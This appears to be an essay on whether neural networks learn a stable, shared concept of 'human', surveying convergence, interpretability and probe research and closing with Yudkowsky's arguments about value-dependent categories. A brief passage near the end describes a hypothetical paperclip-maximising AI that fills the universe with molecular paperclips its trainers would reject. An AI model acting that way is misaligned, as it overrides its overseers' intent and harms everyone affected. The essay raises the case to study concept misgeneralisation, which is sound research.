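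Whatever their cause, these errors differ from uncertainty about uploaded minds or extinct relatives of humans. Every reasonable version of "human" includes children and people with Down syndrome, so errors about them fall within the concept rather than at its boundary. A high average score can hide these errors just as easily as it hides mistakes about rare boundary cases.

Real boundary cases, such as a lifelike robot or a human embryo, are harder to test because researchers can't score a network's answer without first agreeing on the right one.

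There is some evidence that newer models recognize people more reliably, such as the near-perfect result for Amazon's system, but little evidence that they have lost their defaults. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026), the most recent large study of gender, covers 12 models ranging from simple word embeddings to frontier systems. All 12 associated more abstract words and phrases more closely with men, though the average correlation between a term's concreteness and its association with men was only −0.17, which accounts for about 3 percent of the variation. The study tested concepts in general rather than words for people, so it doesn't directly repeat the test by Bailey and colleagues, but it suggests that gender associations from the web have survived in recent models.

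### Learning from data that people made

These experiments give good evidence that networks can form representations of people without anyone defining "human" for them. However, all the networks learned from material that people made. People film other people, put them in the center of the picture and write mostly about human concerns. A category for humans would be far more useful to a network learning from this material than to one learning about the Earth from satellite pictures and soil samples.

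A learner that observed the human population directly would have no obvious reason to place "people" closer to men than to women. Networks seem to have learned this association from the people who wrote their training text. If writers can shift the center of the concept, finding the concept in a network trained on their text doesn't show that the network would have formed it without them.

Xu and colleagues came closer to removing human influence, since their network never saw a face, but people had still taken its photographs and chosen the categories it learned to recognize. A better test would train a network on recordings from automatic sensors in places where people are only a small part of what happens. The wide genetic and physical gap between humans and other living species is a reason to expect that such a network would still find the category, but none of these experiments tests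 that theoretical prediction.

This may not matter much for an AI that learns mainly from human text and video, as current models do, because its training data will be full of people. It would matter more for a future system that learned mostly from its own experiments or from data that other AIs generated.

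## Do different networks, and people, arrive at the same concepts?

Two networks can both represent people and still group them differently. To check for this, researchers give both networks the same items and compare which items produce similar activity in each. Each network's activity is a list of numbers, but comparing the lists number by number wouldn't work, because the third number in one may not mean the same thing as the third number in the other, and the lists may differ in length.

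### Measuring agreement on six items

Suppose three networks, A, B and C, each place the same six items on a line. Real networks use spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but one dimension is enough to show how the measures work. The unit is the distance between the nurse and the child.

| Network | Nurse | Child | Chimpanzee | Gorilla | Humanoid robot | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
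| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 11 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 14 | 15 |

The main measure in this debate is *mutual nearest neighbors*. For each item, you list the k other items closest to it in each network, count how many are on both lists, and divide by k. The score is the average over all items, so it runs from 0 to 1.

With k = 1, networks A and B agree perfectly, because both pair the nurse with the child, the chimpanzee with the gorilla, and the two robots with each other. With k = 2, their score falls to 0.5 because the nurse's second neighbor is the chimpanzee in A and the humanoid robot in B, and every other item has a similar mismatch. A score of 0.5 is barely better than chance, since two random pairs drawn from the five other items overlap by 0.4 on average.

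Other measures use the distances themselves. *Representational similarity analysis* lists the distance between every pair of items in each network and correlates the two lists. The correlation is −0.10 for A and B. *Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, also uses all the pairs but gives most weight to the main directions in which the items vary.

Even very high agreement about which things are alike doesn't determine where a category ends. Networks A and C score 1 on mutual nearest neighbors with k = 1 or k = 2, and their distances have a correlation of 0.96. But suppose the category "human" covers everything within five units of the nurse. A's category then includes both apes, B's includes both robots, and C's includes only the nurse and the child. If the boundary were in each network's widest gap instead, A and C would have the same category, but it would include the apes.

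### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. It treats a picture and its caption as two projections of the same event, like the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave. On this view, networks should recover more of the reality behind both as they improve.

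They give three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, if there is one. And networks tend to learn simple solutions, which should keep large ones from doing the same thing in needlessly different ways.

Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealized case. Some networks learn by telling observations that occurred close together in time from observations paired at random. With enough data, such a network represents the similarity of two observations, up to a constant, as

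similarity(a, b) = log [P(a and b together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

For example, if nurses appear in 1 percent of scenes and hospital beds in 2 percent, they would appear together by chance in 0.02 percent. If they appear together in 0.5 percent, 25 times as often as by chance, their similarity is log 25. If every event had exactly one possible picture and one possible caption, these frequencies would be the same in pictures and in text, and both networks would learn the same similarities.

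Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech" has no obvious picture. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that networks can't fully converge if their inputs contain different information.

Their experiments support a weaker version of the hypothesis. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks had more similar representations. The researchers also compared language models with vision models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Better language models agreed more closely with the vision models about which items were most similar. But the highest score was only 0.16, and the researchers leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

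### What survived the corrections

A larger network can seem to agree more with others just because it is larger. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons. When a network represents each item with thousands of numbers and there are only about a thousand items, some patterns match by chance, which raises measures such as CKA. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to score high by luck.

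Their correction shuffles the items so that each picture has the wrong caption, recalculates the best match, and repeats this many times. The score that only 5 percent of shuffles exceed becomes the new zero:

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

Anything below the threshold counts as zero. An observed score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 would therefore become 0.17.

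Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which things are near each other but not on how far apart things are, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

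*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers still don't agree on what the networks are supposed to be converging on.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that mutual nearest neighbors ignores distances while CKA depends on them. The two measures differ in more than scale, so the contrast between near and far may be the wrong one. The paper therefore introduces a large-scale measure that also ignores distances. It joins all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links, then counts the links that two networks share. In the six-item example, A and C share all five links, while A and B share three.

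On the same 204 pairs of models, this measure gave nearly the same results as mutual nearest neighbors, with a correlation of 0.968. Agreement between networks weakened at both scales when You and colleagues also required distances to match. One moderately strict rule gives a shared link about 39 percent of its weight if the two networks' distances differ by a tenth. Under that rule, the average score fell to 39 percent of its original value for neighbors and 35 percent for links. Some fall is inevitable under a stricter rule, but better models also no longer stood out as clearly from weaker ones, which is more informative.

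This matters for "human" because the case for the concept rests partly on the wide gap between people and everything else. Two networks could both place apes closest to people, and so share every link, but differ in how wide the gap is. The case for treating people as a separate kind would be weaker for a network with a narrow gap.

### A test with 15 million items

All of these comparisons used only 1,024 captioned pictures. With so few, a picture of a teacher may count as a neighbor of a picture of a nurse only because the set contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million items to choose from. With k = 10, the score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so having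 more items does not by itself explain the fall.

The score held steady when k grew with the collection, so that each item's neighbors were always the closest 1 percent. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 is also about 1 percent, which suggests that the "local" agreement Gröger and colleagues found was agreement about broad categories. No one has yet run the same test on the links that You and colleagues measured.

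Koepke and colleagues give the example of a car. Among millions of pictures, a vision model finds another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car. Both matches are sensible. Longer captions improved the match between vision and language models only up to about 100 to 250 words. Six language models agreed closely on how to order items within a category, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, so the fine detail is not noise, but text and pictures seem to organize it differently.

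The original trend has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones agreed less with vision models than expected from their scores on reasoning tests.

These results are encouraging about typical cases of "human" but much less so about borderline ones. A vision model and a language model would probably both put nurses near teachers and far from bridges. But the vision model might place a lifelike android among people, while the language model might place it among machines. Even if they agreed, that might not settle whether the android is human. For example, both networks could give it the same ten neighbors, five people and five robots, and their score for it would be a perfect 1.

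### Comparing networks with people

Psychologists can't record a person's concepts as a list of numbers, so they infer them from choices. In an *odd-one-out* task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. From millions of choices, a program gives each object a score on a few dozen dimensions, such as "animal-related" or "red". Two objects are similar if they score highly on the same dimensions, and the program adjusts the scores until they predict the choices:

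P(k is the odd one out) = e^s(i,j) ÷ (e^s(i,j) + e^s(i,k) + e^s(j,k))

Here s(i,j) is the similarity of objects i and j. Suppose the similarity is 2 for a nurse and a chimpanzee, 1 for a nurse and a robot, and 0 for a chimpanzee and a robot. Then the robot is the odd one out 67 percent of the time, the chimpanzee 24 percent and the nurse 9 percent.

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares 4.7 million choices that 12,340 people made about 1,854 everyday objects with matching sets of choices from ChatGPT-3.5, which read descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which saw pictures. Both models are now old. Each set of choices produced 66 dimensions. People and both models shared 38 of them under a fairly loose standard (a correlation above 0.2).

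The researchers labeled one dimension from people's choices "body-/people-related" and another "body part-related". The closest labels for the models were "body part-related" for ChatGPT and "body-parts" for Gemini, and neither model had a dimension labeled for people in general. This is weak evidence that the models lacked one, because the researchers chose each label, only a word or two long, after looking at the highest-scoring objects. The task also used everyday objects, so it was unlikely to bring out the difference between a person and an ape.

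Du and colleagues also found that Gemini's dimensions matched activity in brain regions that respond to faces and bodies. However, they used CLIP to get scores for the pictures in the brain study, which may have contributed to the match.

People and models differed most in how they used appearance. People often grouped objects by color or shape, while ChatGPT relied more on what objects were for and made finer distinctions of meaning, such as between livestock and wild animals. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) similarly found that concepts derived from language models predicted people's odd-one-out choices less well on visual dimensions. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,400 words and found that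 text alone was not enough to recover features that depend on the senses and movement.

A network that learns from pictures can err in the opposite direction. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compared the same 4.7 million human choices with 20 million simulated choices by VGG-16, an image classifier. It found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Most of the human dimensions concerned meaning, while many of the network's concerned appearance or a mixture of the two. The overall correlation between the similarity judgments of people and the network was 0.55.

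Even dimensions that seemed to match could include different things. People's animal dimension consistently picked out animals, but the network's gave some animals very low scores and cages and mesh high ones, presumably because animals often appear behind them in photographs. Mahner and colleagues also found many cases where people and the network made the same choice for different reasons, so comparing choices alone would not have revealed the difference.

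A network that learned mostly from pictures might therefore end up with the "human body" concept from the earlier example of uploaded minds, and one that learned mostly from text with the "human mind" concept. This is a guess based on experiments with objects, since none of these studies tested boundary cases. People also disagree with one another, so they may not share a single concept that a network could match exactly. In the 2025 study of language models, people disagreed often enough that no method could predict their choices with more than about 68 percent accuracy, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

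### Is it the world or the training data?

Networks could agree because they have found the same structure in the world, or because they all learned from pictures and text that people made. People choose the subjects, and their cameras record roughly the light that human eyes can see, at sizes and speeds that suit us. Two networks trained on this material would probably end up with similar categories even if a mind with other senses and interests would divide the world differently.

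Koepke and colleagues consider agreement on broad categories unsurprising because pictures and text from the internet overlap so much. Huh and colleagues raise the related worry that researchers often try to build systems that resemble human minds, and keep the designs that do.

Better models agree more, but this could reflect either the world's structure or the habits of the people who made their data, since a better model should capture more of both. Adding satellite pictures and medical scans would only partly separate these explanations, because people also chose what those instruments measure. Still, choosing where to point a camera doesn't create what it records, and people had reasons for settling on the categories they use.

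Models of molecules and materials offer a better test, since atoms don't depend on human culture. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models. Some took molecules as strings of letters, some took the positions of atoms in space, and others worked on proteins. Models with these different inputs had clearly related representations. Letter-based and position-based models agreed more than the best reported agreement between language and vision models. Agreement between models of protein sequences and models of protein structures was nearly twice as high again. Among models that predict the energy of materials, the more accurate ones had representations more like those of the best model.

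So convergence doesn't require photographs or stories about people. But the same study partly supports the critics, because training data affected a model's representation more than its design did. Two versions of a model called MACE, one trained on small molecules and the other on materials, had very similar designs but sharply different representations. Many of the training sets also came from simulations, so they reflect physicists' choices about what to simulate and how.

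The models did worst on structures very unlike their training data. Nearly all of them produced similar representations of these structures, which contained little information. By some measures, the representations were more alike than those of familiar materials, but only because the models had all lost the same distinctions. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that today's models don't yet represent truly universal structure.

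An AI that meets an unfamiliar kind of being could make the same mistake. If several networks all grouped uploaded minds with ordinary software, this could be because uploads belong there, or because none of the networks had learned to tell the two apart. Researchers would need to check how well each network could distinguish individual uploads before giving the agreement any weight.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

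A useful experiment would compare two networks that share neither data nor human choices about what to record. One could learn from heat-sensing cameras at randomly chosen places in one region, and the other from microphones and ground-vibration sensors in another. Neither would be trained on captions or labels. Researchers would then use all the sensors at once to record a few thousand new events, including some with people, animals and machines, and calculate the corrected neighbor score.

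If the structure of the world drives convergence, both networks should group people together, and their agreement should grow as they improve. If shared human choices drive it, agreement about people should be close to the level that shuffling produces, even if the networks agree about things like wind and rain. Low agreement about people could also mean that people were too rare in the recordings, or that the sensors captured too little about them. A second pair of networks should therefore learn from ordinary films and text in which people are equally rare, and a third pair from automatic recordings in busy cities.

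The test also needs a separate step for the boundary of the concept, because networks might have nearly identical neighbors for ordinary people and still classify humanoid robots differently. Researchers could give each network the same ten labeled examples, five of people and five of other things, fit a simple classifier to its representations, and compare the results on apes, moving mannequins and humanoid robots. Repeating this with different examples would show how much the results depend on the examples chosen.

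A simpler experiment would change the captions on a large set of pictures but keep the pictures the same. Researchers could rewrite the captions so that one invented word covers both nurses and humanoid robots, but no other people. They would train one language model on the original captions and another on the rewritten ones, then compare each with the same vision model. If the second language model represented nurses as more like robots and less like teachers than the first did, it should agree less with the vision model. The size of that drop would give a rough measure of how much of the original agreement came from the caption writers' choice of words.

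## Does a concept stay the same as a network is trained further or examined more closely?

Two networks that share a concept of "human" today could each lose it with more training. Researchers can check whether a concept lasts by comparing earlier and later versions of one network, or by examining a finished network in increasing detail. These are the nearest available tests of whether a concept survives ontology refinement, but none of the networks revises its own categories because it has found them inadequate, as an AI doing its own research might. People decide what these networks learn next, how large they are and when training stops.

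### Following features through training

One way to follow a concept through training is to fit a separate sparse autoencoder to each saved version, or *checkpoint*, of the network and match up their features. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes this matching as error-prone, because autoencoders that start from different random numbers learn partly different features.

A *crosscoder* avoids the matching. It is a sparse autoencoder that reads several checkpoints at once and gives each feature a single activity level, f, for each input, but a separate direction, d, at each checkpoint t:

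activity at checkpoint t ≈ b(t) + f1(x) × d1(t) + f2(x) × d2(t) + ...

If a feature isn't used at a checkpoint, training shrinks its vector for that checkpoint to nearly zero, so the vector's length across checkpoints shows when the feature forms and fades.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 32 of the 154 public checkpoints of two Pythia language models, which are small by current standards. Most features began to form around training step 1,000 of 143,000. Before that, the models mainly learned how often single words and pairs of words occur.

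Most features persisted once they formed, appearing in more than 60 percent of the 32 checkpoints. That percentage understates how long they lasted, because 11 of the checkpoints come from before step 1,000. A feature that formed at that step and lasted to the end would appear in only 21 checkpoints, or 66 percent. The features' directions changed sharply around step 1,000, and the new directions were almost at right angles to the old ones. After that they turned slowly, and the final directions still clearly resembled the ones from just after the change.

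A network can also keep an ability while the features behind it change. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are" instead of "is", a model has to detect that the subject is plural. Ge and colleagues found three features that were each the most important for this task at different points in training.

Features can become more general too. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes features that first detected particular word fragments and later detected whole groups, such as nouns formed from verbs, with this change continuing even after the model's accuracy had stopped improving. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports that features for categories emerge at clear thresholds of training time and model size. A concept of "person" might similarly begin as separate detectors for words such as "man" and "teacher" and become general later.

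These results are good evidence that features persist, but weaker evidence that they keep responding to the same things. A crosscoder assigns a feature nearly the same activity level at every checkpoint, so it can't easily represent a feature that comes to cover different things. If a network's "human" feature gradually began to respond to robots, the crosscoder would probably show one feature fading while another grew, or an extra feature for robots.

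### Directions can line up and then drift apart

A general concept should work the same way in different settings. Suppose a network represents children, puppies, old people and old dogs. Subtracting its average activity for puppies from its average for children gives a "human" direction for the young, and subtracting its average for old dogs from its average for old people gives one for the old. If the two directions are parallel, the network represents being human in the same way at both ages.

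Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned*, call this agreement *abstraction* and measure it by the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. For a simple network with two yes-or-no concepts, the paper derives exactly how abstraction changes during training. Its final level is

final abstraction = (1 − √(νx × νy)) ÷ (1 + √(νx × νy))

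Here νx is how much the inputs depend on the combination of the two concepts (such as being both human and old), divided by how much they depend on the first concept alone. νy is the same ratio for the answers the network learns to give. If both ratios are 0.25, the final abstraction is 0.75 ÷ 1.25, or 0.6.

If νx × νy is less than 1 and abstraction starts below this final level, it rises past that level and then falls back. The smaller the network's initial weights, the higher the peak and the longer abstraction stays near it. With very small initial weights, the two directions could remain almost parallel for longer than anyone would train the network. So a concept that looked stable throughout training could become less general if training continued.

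The loss would affect anyone using a probe to find the concept. Suppose researchers train a probe to distinguish young people from young dogs, then test it on old people and old dogs. If the two old groups are four standard deviations apart, the theory predicts an error rate of about 2 percent when abstraction is 1 and about 12 percent when it is 0.6.

The exact results depend on strong simplifying assumptions, but some of the predictions hold more widely. In an image network that learned about colored shapes, abstraction also rose, then fell and leveled off well below 1. Experiments on small image networks, repeated with 20 random seeds, confirmed that larger initial weights lower the peak and that deeper networks end up with more abstraction.

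### What fine-tuning changes

*Fine-tuning* is further training for a particular purpose, such as turning a base model into a chat assistant. Researchers can apply a crosscoder to both models and look for features whose direction is close to zero in the base model, which fine-tuning should have created. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) gives reasons to doubt most of the apparently new features that a common type of crosscoder finds. Relatively few of them have a clear interpretation, and they may not be specific to the chat model. Fine-tuning may therefore create fewer concepts than such comparisons suggest.

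A change in the direction that represents a concept does not by itself show that the concept has changed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for a base model can still work after distillation, which trains the model on another model's outputs.

### A prompt can rearrange familiar words

A language model's representations can also change without further training. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then moved repeatedly from one square to a neighboring one and gave Llama 3.1 8B the resulting long list of words. To predict the next word, the model had to infer which words were neighbors.

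After the model had read enough of the list, its average activity for the 16 words formed a grid too. The sum of the squared distances between neighboring words' representations, used to track this change, reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. In a similar experiment with words arranged in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their usual meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other in a later one, as the ring required.

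Stronger associations were harder to displace. Language models represent the days of the week as a ring in their usual order. When Park and colleagues arranged the days in a different order, the usual ring still accounted for most of the variation in the model's activity, and the new ring appeared only in directions that accounted for less of it. The model did learn to follow the new order, but *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models often can't apply such representations flexibly.

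"Human" has many strong associations, so it may behave more like "Monday" than like "apple". But a conversation can reverse how a model represents a claim. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples, the probe classified false answers as true.

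The researchers then retrained the probe with opposite-day examples so that this trick no longer caused it to fail. It still failed when they replayed a conversation in which a model discussed its own consciousness. By the end of the conversation, answers to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" had moved to the other side of the probe's dividing line, while answers to general questions, such as those about basic science, had stayed roughly where they were. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

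These changes last only while the text that causes them is in the model's context, because the network's weights stay the same. They are more like playing a role than refining an ontology. They still matter for a safeguard that reads a "human" direction inside a model. A long conversation about whether a robot is a person might change the reading for that robot but not for ordinary people.

### Does a closer look break the concept up?

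A larger sparse autoencoder can describe a network in finer detail, but general features may disappear. *Feature splitting* replaces one feature with several narrower ones. For example, a "punctuation" feature may be replaced by separate features for commas, periods and question marks. *Feature absorption* keeps the general feature but stops it from responding to some of the cases it should cover.

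Absorption happens because training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at once. Suppose a quarter of the words in a text refer to people, and a fifth of those refer to nurses. An autoencoder with one feature for "person" and one for "nurse" would activate both for every nurse, using an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 features per word. It could instead add the "person" direction to the "nurse" feature and turn the "person" feature off for nurses. The reconstruction would be just as accurate, with an average of 0.25 features per word. Anyone who relied on the "person" feature would then wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent nurses as people.

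Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, produced this effect in artificial data with the same frequencies, and proved that absorption improves an autoencoder's training score when one feature always implies another. They also found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to most words that start with S but not to "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature pointed only about a fifth as strongly in the "starts with S" direction as the main feature but was about five times as active, so it supplied roughly as much information that the word starts with S.

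The model was still using the general concept. Turning off the "short" feature made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter, but when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of the feature, turning off the rest had no significant effect.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to "human", from a small model trained on children's stories. An autoencoder with 300 features had one that responded to female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an autoencoder with 1,000 features, the matching feature no longer responded to "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own feature.

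Their remedy, named after Russian nesting dolls, is to train several autoencoders inside one another. In their test on Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the network's activity on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. The small autoencoders don't have the specialized features that come later, so their general features have to stay complete. On the first-letter test, the absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05, and the average number of features per letter fell from three to one. Training took about 50 percent longer, and the reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70 percent of the variation in the network's activity instead of 72.

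The network was the same in both cases, so most of this absorption and splitting came from the tool used to examine it. The narrower features can still reflect real distinctions, since a network that can tell Lily from Sue must represent each of them somehow. But a separate feature for Lily doesn't show that the network has stopped treating Lily as female.

### Is there one correct list of features?

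If autoencoders simply revealed a network's concepts, a large enough one should find them all, and repeated runs should find the same ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the first prediction by moving features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some features improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction, so it had missed something. Others mostly repeated information it already had. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder for GPT-2, 657 had no close match in an autoencoder half its size.

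The features of large autoencoders could also be broken down into parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's features, and it split the "Einstein" feature into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Parts like these accounted for about 55 percent of the variation in the original directions. The researchers concluded that the right size of autoencoder depends on the task.

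Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether autoencoders learn the same features when only the random seed changes, which sets their initial weights. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features. Autoencoders with about 33,000 features each, trained on the smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of features appeared in only one run, and many of these still had clear interpretations. An older type of autoencoder gave more consistent results.

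A later study makes these differences look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the autoencoders were smaller and the matching rule was less strict. More importantly, removing the features that almost never reappeared did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

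The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words, while the stable ones more often represented phrases and broad groups of meanings. Taken together, the unstable features from each run also covered much the same range of activity, so the runs had divided the same region into features differently.

A common concept with a broad meaning, such as "person", therefore has a good chance of being among the stable features. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that even autoencoders improved by nested training may still learn different features from one run to the next.

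### Would kinds of human replace "human"?

A network can have a general concept of "human" even if an autoencoder finds separate features for nurses, children and football players, as long as the network represents all of them as people in the same way. Researchers could check this with the measure of abstraction from Yang and colleagues, by calculating the direction from non-human to human separately for each kind of person and seeing how nearly parallel the directions are. If they are nearly parallel, the general concept is intact, however many narrower features exist.

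If the directions diverged, the network itself would be representing different people as different kinds of thing. This could happen if many other traits also differed between the groups, as they do between the two species of pipistrelle but not between human blood groups. The training data could also cause it, for example if writers described one group of people in very different terms from everyone else. In that case, a probe trained on typical people might miss members of that group.

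### A direct test for "human"

None of the results above is about "human" or "person". The closest is the feature for female words, which Bussmann and colleagues followed across autoencoders of different sizes but not over the course of training.

A direct test could use the public checkpoints of a model such as Pythia. Researchers would write several thousand sentences about many kinds of people, using phrases such as "my neighbor" as well as the word "human", and matching sentences about animals, machines and companies. They would set aside sentences about boundary cases, such as Neanderthals, uploaded minds and lifelike androids. They would not assign correct labels to these cases, because the aim would be to see whether the model's treatment of them changed between checkpoints.

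At each checkpoint, the researchers would train a new probe on some kinds of people and test it on the others. They would also apply the probe from an early checkpoint, unchanged, to later ones. An unchanged probe could fail just because the network's directions had rotated, so they would need to correct for this. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved probes for truthfulness and sentiment between different language models by fitting a linear map on neutral text. The probes kept 81 to 91 percent of their advantage over guessing. The same method should correct for rotation between checkpoints.

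The table shows how the test could tell several kinds of change apart.

| What happens to the concept | Early probe, unchanged | Early probe, after mapping | Directions for different kinds of people | Boundary cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | Works | Works | Nearly parallel | Same scores |
| Its direction rotates | May fail | Works | Nearly parallel | Same scores after mapping |
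| It divides | Works for some kinds of people | Works for some kinds of people | Diverge | May depend on the kind of person they resemble |
| Its boundary moves | Works for ordinary people | Works for ordinary people | Nearly parallel | Scores change |

Repeating the test for "dog" and "chair" would show whether any change was specific to people. Researchers could then train a nested autoencoder with several random seeds to see which narrower features had formed, counting only those that recurred across seeds.

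The test should also check whether the model uses the concept. Researchers could steer each checkpoint toward "human" and see whether it became more likely to continue a sentence with words such as "farmer" instead of "storm". Steering would need a different direction from the probe's. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best directions for detecting and steering a concept differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference between average activities.

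To come closer to a real refinement, the researchers could then continue training two copies of the final checkpoint on invented textbooks and news reports about a newly discovered blood group. The blood group would predict dozens of other traits, from diet to lifespan, in the first copy's texts, but no other traits in the second copy's. If evidence of a real division can split the concept, the "human" directions for people with and without the blood group should diverge more in the first copy than in the second. The researchers could also check whether the first copy still classified both groups as people.

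## Is the boundary of "human" fixed by facts or by what people value?

Researchers can check whether a network's treatment of uploaded minds changes during training, but not whether that treatment is correct, because people disagree about whether an upload is human. More research on uploads might not end the disagreement. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that people draw some boundaries to predict what will happen and others to reflect what they care about. Experiments can show where a predictive boundary should go, but a boundary that reflects what people care about can move even if they learn nothing new about the world.

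### Two poisons and a patient

"Poison" looks like a factual category. Hemlock and carrots are hard to tell apart by sight, but anyone can observe what a dose of each does to a human body.

Yudkowsky then compares two poisons. The first destroys a kidney, and the victim lives with the other one. The second destroys most of the brain but spares the part that controls breathing, so a hospital could keep the body going. Most people would call only the second poison fatal, though a doctor could predict the effects of each without using the word "fatal". According to Yudkowsky, people separate the two because they care much more about brains than about kidneys.

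I think this goes a little too far, because the distinction also helps with prediction. Someone who has lost a kidney will go on talking and making plans, while someone who has lost most of their brain won't, so even a learner with no feelings about either would have reason to put them in different categories. But it would also have reason to form many other categories, such as people who will never walk again, and it couldn't work out from its predictions which of these to treat as dead.

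Yudkowsky's harder case is a patient whose cerebral cortex has mostly turned to fluid but whose body still breathes. He was thinking of Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose family fought in court for years over whether to end her life support. A DNA test would show that such a patient is human, and asking her to solve a math problem would show that she can't. People can't use either result to decide whether turning off the machines would be murder unless they have already agreed which result matters. Yudkowsky calls a category *unnatural* if its boundary depends sensitively on the values of whoever draws it. He still sees value in such categories and thinks moral argument is the way to draw them.

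Both sides of a dispute like this could agree that the patient belongs to the human species. They disagree about whether she is still a person, or still alive in the sense that matters. An AI told to protect humans would have to decide whether that meant keeping her body alive, so it would face the same dispute even if it had a perfect test for human DNA.

### Why a goal needs a sharper boundary

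For most people, "paperclip" is a practical category, so if they are unsure about an object, they can try it on some paper. Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Its trainers show it paperclips and near misses such as staples, and it learns to classify new examples as they would. It then fills the universe with paperclips the size of molecules. The trainers would have said these don't count, but they never thought of them, so the training examples didn't cover them. The AI can't find out by experiment whether they count, and asking the trainers helps only if it already has the right concept of "trainer".

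A reader of Yudkowsky's argument explained that this problem rarely comes up in conversation because, when people describe the world, small differences in what they mean by a word don't matter as long as the same existing things fit both meanings. Two nurses could talk about human patients for their whole careers without discovering that they disagree about whether uploads are human. But an AI with a goal may create things that fit one meaning and not the other. Its training will have done little to prevent this, since mistakes about very rare cases barely reduce predictive accuracy.

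### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

The same problem arises when a familiar thing turns out to have parts. Once Arbital's diamond maximiser learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 still counts as carbon. The agent may know every fact about carbon-14 and still have no answer.

Facts help decide whether carbon-14 diamond should count as diamond once someone wants diamond for a further purpose. Half of any sample of carbon-14 turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, which is a reason to exclude it for someone who wants diamonds to last, but not for someone who wants to wear one tomorrow. An agent that just wants diamond has no further purpose that would make the decay relevant.

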